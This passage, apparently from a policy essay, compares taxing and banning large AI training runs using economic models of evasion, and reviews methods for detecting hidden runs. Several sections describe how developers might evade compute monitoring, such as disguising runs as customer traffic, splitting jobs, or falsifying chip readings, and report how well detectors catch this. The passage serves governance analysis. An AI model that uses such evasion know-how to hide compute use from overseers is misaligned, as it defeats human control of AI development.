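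Underreporting need not make the run larger, however. Sandmo describes a result for firms that evade pollution taxes when the penalty rate rises with the amount hidden. Applied to compute, it means that the developer hides FLOP until the expected penalty for hiding one more equals the tax on it. After that, the developer expects to pay the equivalent of the tax on each extra FLOP, declared or not, so it chooses the same size of run as an honest developer would. The government loses revenue, but the run is no more dangerous. The result doesn't apply to a developer that hides everything, because its expected penalty for each extra FLOP may be lower than the tax.

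The model also seems to predict more cheating than there is. Sandmo notes that realistic estimates put audit rates well below 10%, and at those rates the model predicts that nearly everyone would evade tax. He suggests that fewer people do because they overestimate the chance of detection, because employers report most wages directly to the tax office, and because many would feel guilty about cheating. Developers may also cheat less than the model predicts, since a cloud provider could report its customers' compute and engineers could refuse to falsify records. The 15% and 65% thresholds are therefore probably too high for developers with scruples or an exaggerated fear of inspectors.

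### Fines, shell companies and prison

Becker treated crime as an activity that harms outsiders, like factory smoke. In his model, the right fine equals the harm plus the cost of catching offenders if the authorities catch all of them. If they catch only some, the fine must be higher to make up for those who escape. If we ignore enforcement costs, the fine for $1 billion of expected damage and a 25% chance of detection is $4 billion, the penalty in the example.

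A developer who breaks the ban pays $1 billion on average, the same as it would pay in tax, and the run goes ahead under both policies. Under the ban, the developer also wastes $0.4 billion on concealment, and the run gets no outside checks. Becker would not have objected to the run itself, since he argued that fines equal to the harm would stop only the price-fixing agreements that do more harm than good. In this example, a government that wants no such runs has to set the fine above $10.4 billion.

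A government might set an enormous fine. A textbook chapter on India's data-protection law, in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), considers a firm that could save 100 million rupees (10 crore) a year by ignoring the rules. If punished for a breach, the firm would lose 35 times that amount through the fine and the damage to its reputation, so even a 3% chance of punishment is enough to make it comply. A penalty of 35 times the value of the $3 billion run would be $105 billion, which would deter the developer from breaking the ban if the chance of detection were 2.5%.

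But a court may be reluctant to bankrupt a large employer over one run. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when punishments are very high, which lowers q. The authorities may also punish innocent developers. Stigler (1974) points out in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, that such mistakes encourage crime because obeying the law then gives people less protection from punishment. If honest developers face a 10% chance of the $4 billion fine and cheats face 25%, cheating adds only 15 percentage points of risk. Evasion then costs $1 billion more than honesty, the same as the tax.

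A fine can't take more than the offender has. If a developer sets up a company with $1 billion of assets to carry out the $3 billion run, and the authorities can't reach the parent, breaking the ban costs at most $1.4 billion even when detection is certain, so the ban never deters this company. The $1 billion tax deters it from evading only when the chance of detection is above 60%.

Prison is harder to avoid in this way because it punishes the people who made the decision. It also costs high earners more, as Becker pointed out, since they lose more income. Suppose a manager receives 1% of what the company gains by evading, after concealment costs. She makes $26 million from breaking the ban and $6 million from evading the tax. If she faces a 25% chance of prison and would pay $50 million to stay out, the risk is equivalent to losing $12.5 million. That is enough to deter her from evading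 the tax but not from breaking the ban. To deter her from breaking the ban, the sentence must be long enough that she would pay more than $104 million to avoid it.

The bill by Sanders and Casar sets a maximum prison sentence of 20 years, which might well be long enough to deter evasion. But governments can imprison tax cheats too, so prison favours a ban only if courts punish ban-breakers more severely. Becker expected high earners facing prison to spend more on planning, lawyers, appeals and even bribes, which would make conviction less likely.

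### The value of a model that nobody may sell

The example's least realistic assumption is probably that a secret run is worth as much under a ban as under a tax. A company that trains a banned model can't easily advertise it, sell subscriptions or show it to investors, whereas a company that lies on its tax return can, because a model of that size is still legal.

If secrecy cuts the value of the banned model from $3 billion to $1 billion, breaking the ban is only as profitable as evading the tax. If it cuts the value to $0.6 billion, breaking the ban is profitable only when the chance of detection is below 5%. At a 10% chance of detection, the developer would then evade the tax but obey the ban, the reverse of the original result. If the chance of detection, penalties and concealment costs are the same under both policies, a ban leads to less evasion of this kind whenever the secret model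 is worth less than the tax on an openly trained one.

How much value a model loses by being kept secret depends on what the developer wants it for. A chatbot company needs millions of customers, so it would lose most of the value. A trading firm, a group of hackers, or an AI company that wanted to speed up its own research could use the model privately and lose very little. A ban might even raise the value of a secret model by removing its competitors.

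The developer could also lie about how it trained the model. If the ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a developer that used 3×10^24 FLOP could claim that it stayed under the limit and that better algorithms explain the model's performance. Algorithms improve fast enough to make this plausible, but the same claim would be much harder to believe for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

Another option is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) studies companies that distill a competitor's model, and finds that moderate penalties can stop them if detection is reliable. A developer that broke a ban could distill its own secret model and sell the smaller copy as a legal product. Detection would probably be less reliable in this case, because there would be no wronged competitor to help investigators. The copy would presumably be less capable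 than the original, but selling it could still recover some of the lost value.

The authorities might also confiscate a banned model, whereas a tax office would usually just collect money. If they destroy every copy, the developer gains the $3 billion only if it escapes detection. The chance of detection needed to deter it then falls from 65% to about 37%. But a model is a file, so the authorities may not find every copy.

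### Why stop at a small secret run?

Imposing the same heavy penalty for every banned run may deter some developers but lead the rest to attempt larger runs. Stigler's example is a thief who loses his hand for taking five dollars and so "had just as well take $5,000." Economists call the extra deterrent against a worse offence *marginal deterrence*.

Suppose a developer can hide a small run worth $2 billion or a large one worth $5 billion, and hiding either costs $0.4 billion. If the penalty is $4 billion for either and the chance of detection is 25%, the developer makes $0.6 billion on average from the small run and $3.6 billion from the large one, so it chooses the large one. If the government raises the penalty for the large run to $20 billion, that run costs $5.4 billion on average, more than it is worth, and the developer chooses the small one. Penalties that rise with the size of the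 run require investigators to work out how large a secret run was, and they stop working once the fine exceeds what the developer can pay.

Stigler gives another reason to expect large offences. If each offence has a 25% chance of detection, someone who commits five has about a 76% chance of being convicted at least once. A criminal does better with a few large offences than with many small ones. A ban with a flat penalty might therefore lead to few but very large secret runs, which would be worse if danger depends mainly on the largest run.

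A tax is less likely to have this effect on developers who declare their runs, because they pay more for larger runs. If a developer hides the whole run, a flat penalty for tax evasion has the same flaw as a flat penalty for breaking a ban.

Larger runs are also easier to find, which provides some marginal deterrence even when the penalty is flat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A developer who wants to stay hidden therefore has a reason to stay below that size. But 10,000 H100s running at full rated speed would still perform nearly 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, more than 80 times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

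### Governments that train in secret

Some frontier runs may belong to governments. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) considers how the United States could set up and secure a national project to build superintelligence. A government that fines its own laboratory only moves money between its own accounts, and it's unlikely to imprison officials for following orders.

Taxing military training runs instead of banning them doesn't remove a government's reason to hide them. A company that declares a run loses only the tax, but a government that declares a military run also tells its rivals what it is building, so it might hide the run even if the tax were zero. Other countries could threaten sanctions, but a government that fears losing a war may consider the run worth almost any penalty.

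### If detection differs

Nobody has measured q for either policy. Epoch AI estimates that its public database of data centres covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30% to 79%). Governments can demand records that outside researchers never see. But even once investigators find a data centre, a perfect analysis of the site may not reveal who uses it or how much, as Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

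Some of the results hold even if the chance of detection differs between a tax and a ban. If a tax exceeds the value of a run, the developer gains as much by evading it as by evading a ban. If the penalty is flat, a developer who is already hiding a run has little reason to keep it small. Neither policy does much to restrain a government determined to train in secret.

The claim that a moderate tax leads to fewer secret runs is less certain, because inspectors may spot a banned run more easily than an undertaxed one. With a $4 billion penalty and equal concealment costs, breaking the ban is less tempting than evading the $1 billion tax only if the chance of detection is more than 50 percentage points higher under the ban. If secrecy halves the value of the banned model, the difference needs to exceed only 12.5 points. If secrecy leaves the model worth less than $1 billion, breaking the ban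 is less tempting even when both violations are equally likely to be detected.

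## The argument that prohibition creates traffickers

Banning a good that people want raises its price, and the higher price pays for smugglers, hiding places and bribes. In *The Market for Illegal Goods*, Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006) modeled this familiar argument, with illegal drugs as the main example. They concluded that a tax could reduce drug use by more than the best possible ban and leave almost nobody in the illegal trade. If training runs are enough like drugs, that is a strong reason to tax the runs instead of banning them.

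### How a ban raises the price

The basic model has many competing suppliers with the same costs, so the price of a drug settles at the cost of supplying one more unit. A ban adds to that cost. Suppliers spend money to avoid capture, lose the drugs that police seize, and suffer penalties. The price becomes

P = (c + A)(1 + θ) + θF

Here P is the price to the buyer, and c is the cost of supplying one unit when the trade is legal. A is what a supplier spends per unit on avoiding capture, including the cost of working inefficiently to stay hidden and of having no courts to enforce contracts. F is the monetary penalty for each unit police seize, and θ (theta) is the odds of capture. If police catch one shipment in five, the probability of capture is 20%, but the odds are one to four, or 0.25. The formula uses the odds because the supplier must recover the losses on seized units from sales of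 the units that get through.

Suppose a unit costs 100 to produce (c) and 30 to conceal (A), 0.25 units are seized for each unit sold (θ), and the penalty per seized unit is 200 (F). The price of each unit sold has to cover producing and concealing 1.25 units, which costs 162.5, and a quarter of a penalty, which is 50, so the price is 212.5. Of the 112.5 that the ban adds, 30 covers concealment, 32.5 covers seized goods and 50 covers penalties.

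A supplier who isn't caught makes 82.5 on each unit, while one who is caught loses 330. Over five shipments, the four gains cancel the one loss, so trafficking is no more profitable on average than a legal trade. But the successful traffickers become rich. Becker and colleagues think this explains how they can afford to corrupt officials, and why they have a motive to kill police officers and competitors. Harsher penalties make the successful traffickers even richer, because prices rise to cover penalties that they escape.

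Harsher penalties also make suppliers hide more carefully. In the example, spending another 1 on concealment is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of capture by more than about 0.004. When the penalty rises, a smaller reduction is enough to justify the same spending.

### When fewer sales bring in more money

The *elasticity of demand* is the percentage change in the quantity people buy divided by the percentage change in price. If a 10% price rise cuts sales by 5%, the elasticity is −0.5. Demand is inelastic when the elasticity lies between 0 and −1. A price rise then cuts sales by a smaller percentage, so buyers spend more in total.

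Becker and colleagues put the elasticity for illegal drugs at about −0.5, though estimates vary widely because good data on illegal sales are scarce. The table shows what happens to a legal trade of 1,000 units if a ban raises the price from 100 to 212.5.

| | Legal and untaxed | Banned, elasticity −0.5 | Banned, elasticity −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 1,000 | 686 | 323 |
| Total spending | 100,000 | 146,000 | 69,000 |

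With the lower elasticity, the ban cuts consumption by 31% but increases suppliers' revenue by 46%. Suppliers break even on average, so their revenue equals what they spend on production and concealment plus what they lose to punishment. A ban can therefore reduce drug use and still draw more resources into trafficking.

A ban is expensive because it reduces sales by raising suppliers' costs. Suppose 1,000 units sell at 100 each and the elasticity of demand is −0.5. To cut sales to 995, the government must raise every supplier's costs by 1%. Buyers lose five units that they valued at about 100 each, and supplying the remaining 995 uses about 500 more in resources than supplying all 1,000 did before. Each unit prevented costs society about 200, twice its price, even if enforcement is free. So the ban is worthwhile only if a unit does more than 200 of damage to outsiders, whereas a tax that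 costs nothing to collect is worthwhile if there is any external damage.

### The highest tax that nobody evades

Now suppose the government makes the drug legal and taxes it, but pursues untaxed suppliers exactly as hard as it pursued traffickers. An underground unit still costs 212.5. If the tax is 112, a legal unit costs 212, and underground suppliers can't undercut it. They start paying the tax or go out of business. Consumption is almost the same as under the ban, but the extra 112 goes to the treasury instead of into concealment, confiscation and penalties. (If the penalties were fines, the government would have received that part under the ban as well. Prison sentences bring in nothing.)

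Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, illustrates the saving with an estimate that Americans spend $60 billion a year on illegal drugs. Suppose enforcement accounts for $45 billion of that, and that violence, corruption and prisons cost everyone else another $45 billion. The total cost is $105 billion. If a tax kept the price the same instead, production would cost $15 billion and the treasury would collect the other $45 billion. Even if the government wasted all the revenue, society would be $45 billion better off.

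The tax could also raise the price above its level under the ban. When demand is inelastic, each further cut in consumption under a ban uses up more resources, so at some point the government should stop cutting. Under a tax, production costs fall as sales fall, and the government only has to make evasion unattractive. To collect a tax of 150, it must make an underground unit cost more than 250. It can do this by raising the penalty from 200 to just over 350, which nobody suffers if the threat works. Becker and colleagues use this argument to answer the objection that high taxes drive suppliers underground, and it is why they think the best tax could reduce consumption by more than the best ban.

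But the threat works only as long as the government can carry it out. It must keep paying inspectors even in years when there is nobody to catch, and their budget is easy to cut in those years. If the probability of capture fell from 0.25 to 0.1, an underground unit would cost 163, and evaders could undercut the legal price of 212 by 49.

### Punishing cheats and keeping demand down

The argument holds only if the government can punish tax cheats as hard as traffickers and making the good legal does not greatly increase demand for it. An earlier version, *The Economic Theory of Illegal Goods* (2004), made the stricter assumption that a ban does not reduce demand at all. Becker and colleagues admit that the evidence on demand is unclear.

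Forecasts for cannabis show that replacing a ban with a tax could sharply increase consumption. In *Altered State?*, Kilmer, Caulkins and colleagues (2010) predicted that legalisation in California would cut the pretax retail price, probably by more than 80%. Even with a tax of $50 an ounce and evasion of 25%, they could not rule out a rise in consumption of 50% to 100% or more, according to Medical Xpress (2010). Becker and colleagues could fairly reply that the tax was too low, but a government that chooses a tax for its revenue or popularity may well make the same mistake.

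A more serious objection is that legalisation makes evasion cheaper. Washington Monthly's *Why Illegality Makes Drugs More Expensive Than Taxes Ever Could* (2012) reports an estimate by Caulkins and Lee that cigarettes would cost about $2,000 a pack if they had the same legal disadvantages as cocaine and heroin. Much of the cost of illegal drugs comes from slow manual labour. A crack dealer's worker fills about 100 vials an hour, while even an old machine fills at least 500 sugar packets a minute. Once factories are legal, a tax evader can divert machine-made goods instead of running a secret workshop. In the example, if A falls from 30 to 5, an underground unit costs about 181, and the highest tax that nobody evades falls from 112.5 to about 81.

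A tax on training runs would have this problem too, because tax evaders could use the same data centres and engineers as honest developers. Developers who broke a ban could do the same if the ban covered only training and let data centres keep serving customers. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make secret runs much more expensive by moving nearly all AI chips into monitored buildings.

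Tax evaders could in principle be punished as harshly as people who break a ban, but legislators may hesitate to imprison someone for decades over a run that would have been legal if they had paid the tax. The model also depends on evaders being as likely to be caught under the tax as under the ban, which the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer have given reasons to doubt. Faivre and Cen see the tax system's existing independent public auditing as an advantage of taxes. Auditors may be good at finding undeclared income, but undeclared FLOP would be new to them.

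The condition on demand probably fails for commercial AI, because a chatbot company can't openly sell a banned model. If illegality halves demand in the drug example, the ban leaves 343 units instead of 686. To reduce sales that far, the government would need a tax of 750, which would raise the price to 850. To stop suppliers from evading that tax, the penalty would have to rise from 200 to more than 2,750. The argument for a tax is stronger for developers who would use the model privately, since illegality reduces their demand much less.

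### Few buyers

Frontier training runs have no street market. The developer is usually both supplier and customer, so the "price" of a secret run is what it costs to carry one out. There are very few customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks five leading developers, whose estimated computing power at the end of 2025 ranged from about 600,000 H100-equivalents at SpaceXAI to 1.7 million at OpenAI. However, Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably isn't used for frontier AI, so other chip owners might attempt a secret run.

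With so few developers, a ban could create a trafficking problem or nearly eliminate frontier training, depending on how much each developer would pay for a run. Suppose a run normally costs $0.5 billion and secrecy adds the $1.4 billion from the earlier example, so a secret run costs $1.9 billion. If five developers would pay up to $10 billion, $8 billion, $6 billion, $5 billion and $1 billion, four of them break the ban, and total spending on runs rises from $2.5 billion to $7.6 billion. But if the last four would pay no more than $1.5 billion each, only the first breaks the ban, and spending falls to $1.9 billion.

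The available estimates of elasticity are for customers who use finished models. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied sales on a marketplace for tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for. When one provider of an open model raised its price by 1%, its sales fell by about 1.1%. Many of those customers would have switched to another provider, so the elasticity for the whole market must be smaller. *State of AI* (2026), using data from the same marketplace, also calls overall demand inelastic.

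Developers' demand for frontier runs may be even less sensitive to price, because the final run is a small part of R&D compute spending. At OpenAI it is about 10%, so a tax that doubled the cost of the run would raise the total by only about 10%. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found shares of 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, so it could also afford $1.4 billion for secrecy.

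Demand would be more elastic if developers had a good substitute for their own frontier runs, such as copying another developer's model. According to Anthropic, MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. A follower that can do this may give up its own run when the price rises. The leader has nobody to copy, and under a ban that worked everywhere, followers would have no new frontier model to copy either. Based on this thin evidence, I think demand is probably inelastic among leaders and more elastic among followers.

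### Expensive chips

Seizure hurts a secret developer more than a drug trafficker because the developer loses chips it expected to use for many runs. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million. The formula counts only the cost of the run that is caught. If the developer also loses chips worth another 400 in the example's units, the effect is the same as raising the penalty from 200 to 600. The cost of an underground run rises from 212.5 to 312.5, and so does the tax the government can collect.

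However, many developers don't own their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so if a government seized the chips, the cloud company would lose them. This could be useful, because it would give cloud companies a reason to check what their customers are doing. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a government would have few owners to persuade.

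New traffickers would also find it hard to enter the business. When the United States banned alcohol, most legal producers left the trade, and Becker and colleagues note that people more skilled at evasion and bribery replaced them. Frontier AI chips are far harder to make in secret than spirits, which someone can distil in a shed. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and another, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. They consider a covert chip factory infeasible today.

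Secret developers would therefore depend on existing chips or on diverting new ones from legal buyers. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that they could trace much of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. That would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips, if one group could gather them.

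### The cheapest evader

Suppose one supplier is better at hiding than the rest, spending only 10 per unit on concealment and having a 0.1 chance of being caught. Each unit it supplies underground costs it 141, so it evades any tax above 41, while ordinary suppliers pay taxes of up to 112.5. If it could expand without limit, it would undercut everyone else, and the government could collect no more than 41 per unit from anyone. If it can supply only 100 units, the government can still charge the others 112, but the skilled evader makes a profit of 71 on each unit it sells.

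A secret AI developer probably couldn't take the whole market by being cheaper. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar ability, yet supplied less than 30% of tokens. But the developer doesn't need customers to endanger others. If evading a $1 billion tax would cost four developers $1.4 billion each on average and a fifth only $0.3 billion, the tax leads to one secret run, provided all five runs are worth more than the tax. The government could prevent that run by lowering the tax below $0.3 billion, but revenue would fall from $4 billion to at most $1.5 billion, and some runs that do more harm than they are worth would become profitable.

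Becker and colleagues would raise the penalty instead. It has to rise from 200 to 915 to make the skilled supplier's costs equal to everyone else's. If the supplier's probability of capture is 0.02, the penalty has to be about 5,000, or 50 times the legal cost of a unit. Both figures are too low if the supplier responds by hiding more carefully, as the model predicts. Becker and colleagues concede that some offenders can't pay large fines, so the government would have to imprison them or punish them in other costly ways.

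Small training runs are the easiest to hide. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container whose cooling equipment looks like ordinary air conditioning. A site with 1,000 H100s needs chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 10,000 needs a row of cooling towers that looks odd beside such a small building.

This argument favours a tax that rises with expected damage. At full rated speed, 1,000 H100s could perform nearly 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Under the rising schedule in the earlier example, where a run of 10^26 FLOP is taxed at $10 million, the tax on that run would be about $75,000. Nobody would hide $31 million worth of chips to save that amount. Under the draft treaty, the same run would be more than eight times the limit, so a developer would have to hide it. A ban with a low threshold could therefore create many small traffickers who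 would have operated openly under the tax.

Large companies may be able to hide much bigger runs cheaply by passing them off as customer traffic. A run on 100,000 H100-equivalents would have used only about 6% of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. Measuring electricity use would make this much harder. The detector in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* caught 44% of the best-disguised runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. The one-day figure puts the odds of detection at about 6.7 to 1. If a legal run costs 100 (c), the extra compute needed for the disguise adds 93 (A). With a penalty of 200, and if the authorities act on every detection, a secret run costs about 2,800, or 28 times as much as a legal one.

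Installing meters can therefore raise the highest tax the government is able to collect much more than increasing fines can. Once the government has metered the data centres it knows about, evasion costs least for whoever has enough chips in a building it hasn't found.

### When one run could be catastrophic

Becker and colleagues agree that, leaving aside the cost of enforcement, the ideal legal quantity of a good is zero if it harms outsiders more than it benefits buyers. A frontier run worth $3 billion that does $100 billion of expected damage is an extreme example of such a good. A tax equal to the damage would effectively ban the run, so underground suppliers would have no legal market to return to.

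The government could preserve a legal trade by charging less than $3 billion, but it would then be allowing $100 billion of expected damage to prevent secret runs. That makes sense only if the secret runs under a ban would be more dangerous in total than the legal ones. Manhattan Institute's *Legalization, Decriminalization, and Other Alternatives to Prohibitions That Create Illegal Markets* warns that prohibition often shrinks an activity but makes what remains more harmful per unit. Even so, the extra harm per run would have to outweigh the fall in the number of runs.

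The waste caused by drug prohibition also matters less here. In the Chicago Booth example, enforcement adds $45 billion to the cost of a $60 billion trade. Spending $1.4 billion to hide a training run is a small loss compared with $100 billion of expected damage. Ignoring enforcement costs, at an elasticity of −0.5, a ban on runs that cost $0.5 billion is better than no policy if each run does more than $1 billion of damage. A tax may still be better than a ban if some runs are worth more than the damage they risk.

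The model also assumes that harm adds up over many units, so a drug policy that prevents 95% of consumption prevents most of the harm, and the remaining use is tolerable. With AI training, most of the danger may remain if the 5% of compute that a policy fails to prevent is one very large secret run.

Becker and colleagues recommend that authorities concentrate on small, new and financially weak suppliers, because driving them out raises the price, while pursuing large and efficient ones may be wasteful. This would be bad advice for training runs, because large and efficient evaders are the most able to carry out a catastrophic run.

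## Whether a ban is easier to police than a tax

Glaeser and Shleifer explained in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* (2001) why tax evaders may be harder to catch than people who break a ban. They noticed that governments often forbid or limit things that most economists would rather tax, such as Sunday liquor sales, building in residential areas and hunting out of season. They argued that governments do this partly because it costs less to find people who break a simple rule.

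### The liquor shop on Sunday

Suppose a government wants to discourage liquor sales on Sundays. If it charges an extra tax, customers can still buy liquor by paying it, but a shopkeeper can evade the tax by recording Sunday's sales as Saturday's, and an inspector has to go through the books to catch this. If the government bans Sunday sales, the inspector only has to drive past to see whether the shop is open. Neighbours can also report an open shop to the police, whereas they can't tell whether a shopkeeper has paid the right tax.

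In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, an enforcer gains A from a conviction, perhaps through promotion or a reward. Proving a violation costs c under either policy. Finding a violation of the ban costs nothing, but finding unpaid tax costs a further K. The table shows what happens if c is $100 and K is $400.

| Value of a conviction | Under a ban | Under a tax |
|---|---|---|
| $50 (A is below c) | Nobody enforces it, and every shop opens | Nobody enforces it, and no shop pays |
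| $300 (A is between c and K + c) | Every shop closes | Nobody enforces it, and no shop pays |
| $900 (A is above K + c) | Every shop closes | Shops with valuable sales open, and half of them cheat |

In the first case neither policy works, and the government might as well not regulate the shops. In the second, only the ban works. It stops some sales worth more than the harm they do, but Glaeser and Shleifer assume that closing every shop is better than letting them all sell untaxed. People who fear a catastrophe from frontier AI would probably assume the same about training runs.

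In the third case the tax gives the best result for society, even though many shops cheat. The share of shops that cheat settles at K/(A − c), here 400/800, because at that share an inspector who opens a shop's books breaks even on average. (Glaeser and Shleifer call this the share who pay, but the equation makes sense only for the share who cheat.) If the fine is four times the tax, inspectors catch a quarter of the cheats. A cheat therefore pays as much on average as an honest shopkeeper, and only shops with valuable sales stay open.

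So in this model a ban never leads to more evasion than a tax and usually leads to less. The tax is better in the third case because it allows the valuable sales, not because it reduces evasion.

A government could try to reach the third case by paying inspectors more for each conviction. Glaeser and Shleifer warn that large rewards also encourage inspectors to bring false charges. A simple rule makes this less likely, because a judge can more easily check whether a shop was open than whether its accounts were right.

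### Shopkeepers who hide

Becker and colleagues reply that finding hidden production is expensive. A shopkeeper who wants to break the Sunday law sells from the back door or a cellar, so the police need informers and searches to find him. If finding a hidden seller costs H, the ban is cheaper to police only when H is less than K. If H is also $400, the ban loses its advantage in the middle row of the table, because nobody would spend $400 to enforce it for a $300 reward.

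Glaeser and Shleifer's argument therefore works best for activities that people can't hide, such as building a house, which the neighbours would notice. Liquor sales fit the argument less well than they first appear to, because smugglers, unlike shops, can do without passing customers.

Rahman argues that nobody can hide a data centre big enough for frontier training. If a government banned all large data centres, inspectors could find most violations from satellite pictures and electricity records, without needing to know what the chips were doing.

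That ban would also stop the data centres from serving chatbot customers, running weather forecasts and doing other work people want. A ban on training alone leaves them running, so an inspector outside sees the same building whether or not anyone inside is breaking the law. In this respect, a forbidden training run is much more like false bookkeeping than an open shop.

### Finding the building

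A developer could train in a building that the authorities don't know about. The authorities would have to find the building under either policy, so this kind of evasion is as hard to detect under a ban as under a tax.

The difficulty of finding a data centre depends mostly on its size, since satellite detection becomes unreliable below about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above that size. Inspectors could visit that many, even if the number has since doubled. The estimate for data centres above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, is 10,000 to 30,000, and a building that uses so little electricity looks much like those of millions of other commercial customers.

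These figures are for owners who aren't trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined owner might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult. Chip sales records help identify such owners because they show who bought the chips, even when nobody knows where the chips are.

### Telling training from serving customers

Inside a known data centre, inspectors have to work out what the chips are doing. When a model answers a customer, data passes through it in one direction. In training, the chips also work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, and then update the parameters. A large run repeats this cycle about once a second, so its electricity use rises and falls in a regular rhythm.

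*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy when operators cooperate, but that power use alone can't distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Researchers have since tried finer measurements and tested detection against operators who disguise their work.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature and memory use, and tests 162 kinds of work on nine types of chip. An owner might falsify those readings, so *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) uses an inspector's own probe, clamped around a chip's power cable. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also uses a probe, but to detect anything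 that differs from the work the owner declared. Inspectors can also meter a whole building.

| Study | What it measures | Ordinary training | Disguised training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | 98.2% accuracy | 43% to 87% in the hardest cases | The owner must be unable to alter the readings |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | 97% accuracy | 48% to 88% in the hardest case, or at least 98% with an extra test | Inspectors need access to the chip |
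| Kimpson | Current to one chip, compared with declared work | At least 99.9% caught | At least 99.9% caught | Inspectors need honest recordings of the declared work |
| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Electricity for a whole site | At least 96% caught in five minutes | At least 87% caught in a day | The data were simulated |

These are good results for such a new field. But each current probe monitored only one chip, and Kimpson's chip trained a model with only 168 million parameters. He also didn't test an operator who studies the detector and adapts to it.

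False alarms are a problem too. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of honest work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A frontier run uses thousands of chips in sync, so inspectors could probably ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when many chips raise alarms at the same time. Nobody has shown how well this works in a real data centre.

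A ban on training is no easier to police than a tax if inspectors can't tell whether chips are training a model or serving customers. They can neither enforce the ban nor find an undeclared run that owes tax. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any restriction short of switching off the chips requires checks on how companies use them. Otherwise, a company can follow the rule on the chips that inspectors watch and break it on the rest.

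### Whether a run happened, and how large it was

Once inspectors have found a training run, a ban is easier to enforce than a tax because they only have to show that the run exceeded the limit, while a tax office has to show by how much. Suppose a run used 10^26 FLOP and the limit is 10^24. An estimate that is off by a factor of ten would still prove that the developer broke the ban, but it would be too imprecise to set a tax bill, which might come to $10 million or $100 million.

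Electricity meters are better at showing that a run took place than at measuring how much computation it used. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies how much extra work a chip could do without its total energy use looking suspicious. The energy needed per operation varies widely, so the same total can reflect a little computation or a lot. In the worst case, inspectors using only the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's nominal capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than the kind that defines their capacity.) When inspectors could also re-run the declared work and make several other checks, the figure fell to 5.9%.

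A tax office would do better to start from cloud billing records. Many developers rent their chips, and cloud companies record how many each customer uses and for how long. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these companies could probably work out what type of job a customer ran and how much compute it used, without seeing the customer's code or data. A cloud company's reports would give the tax office less assurance when the company is also the developer, as Google is.

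Developers might also split one run into several jobs, as money launderers split deposits to stay below the amount that banks must report. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) argues that cloud companies could usually detect this. It assumes that fewer than ten companies can host a frontier run, and that they check their customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body. The aim is to slow a secret run from the usual 100 days or so to three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date. Rahman is more worried about developers who spread a run over many small sites of their own, and recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting and protection for whistleblowers.

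A simple tax can be almost as easy to enforce as a ban. If every run above a threshold owes the same fee, like the fixed charge in Koh and Sanguanmoo's best policy, inspectors only have to check whether the developer paid. The government could publish a register of paid runs, and any run above the threshold that wasn't on it would be illegal. Glaeser and Shleifer considered licences of this kind for polluters, but objected that it is hard to design one that charges for each unit of harm. The fixed fee has the same problem, since a run of 10^28 FLOP owes the same as one of 10^26.

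The simplicity of a ban also has a drawback, because people look for ways around a simple rule. Glaeser and Shleifer give the example of Mexico, which restricted its banks' borrowing from abroad. The banks borrowed anyway, through elaborate contracts that didn't legally count as borrowing. A ban on "training" would start similar arguments about which computations count.

### What an audit with a 6% error could miss

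Inspectors could also check a company's records for all of its chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this compute accounting. The company lists what each chip did, and inspectors verify the list, partly by re-running some of the jobs on computers that both sides trust. They only have to verify enough hours of work that the unverified hours are too few for a forbidden run.

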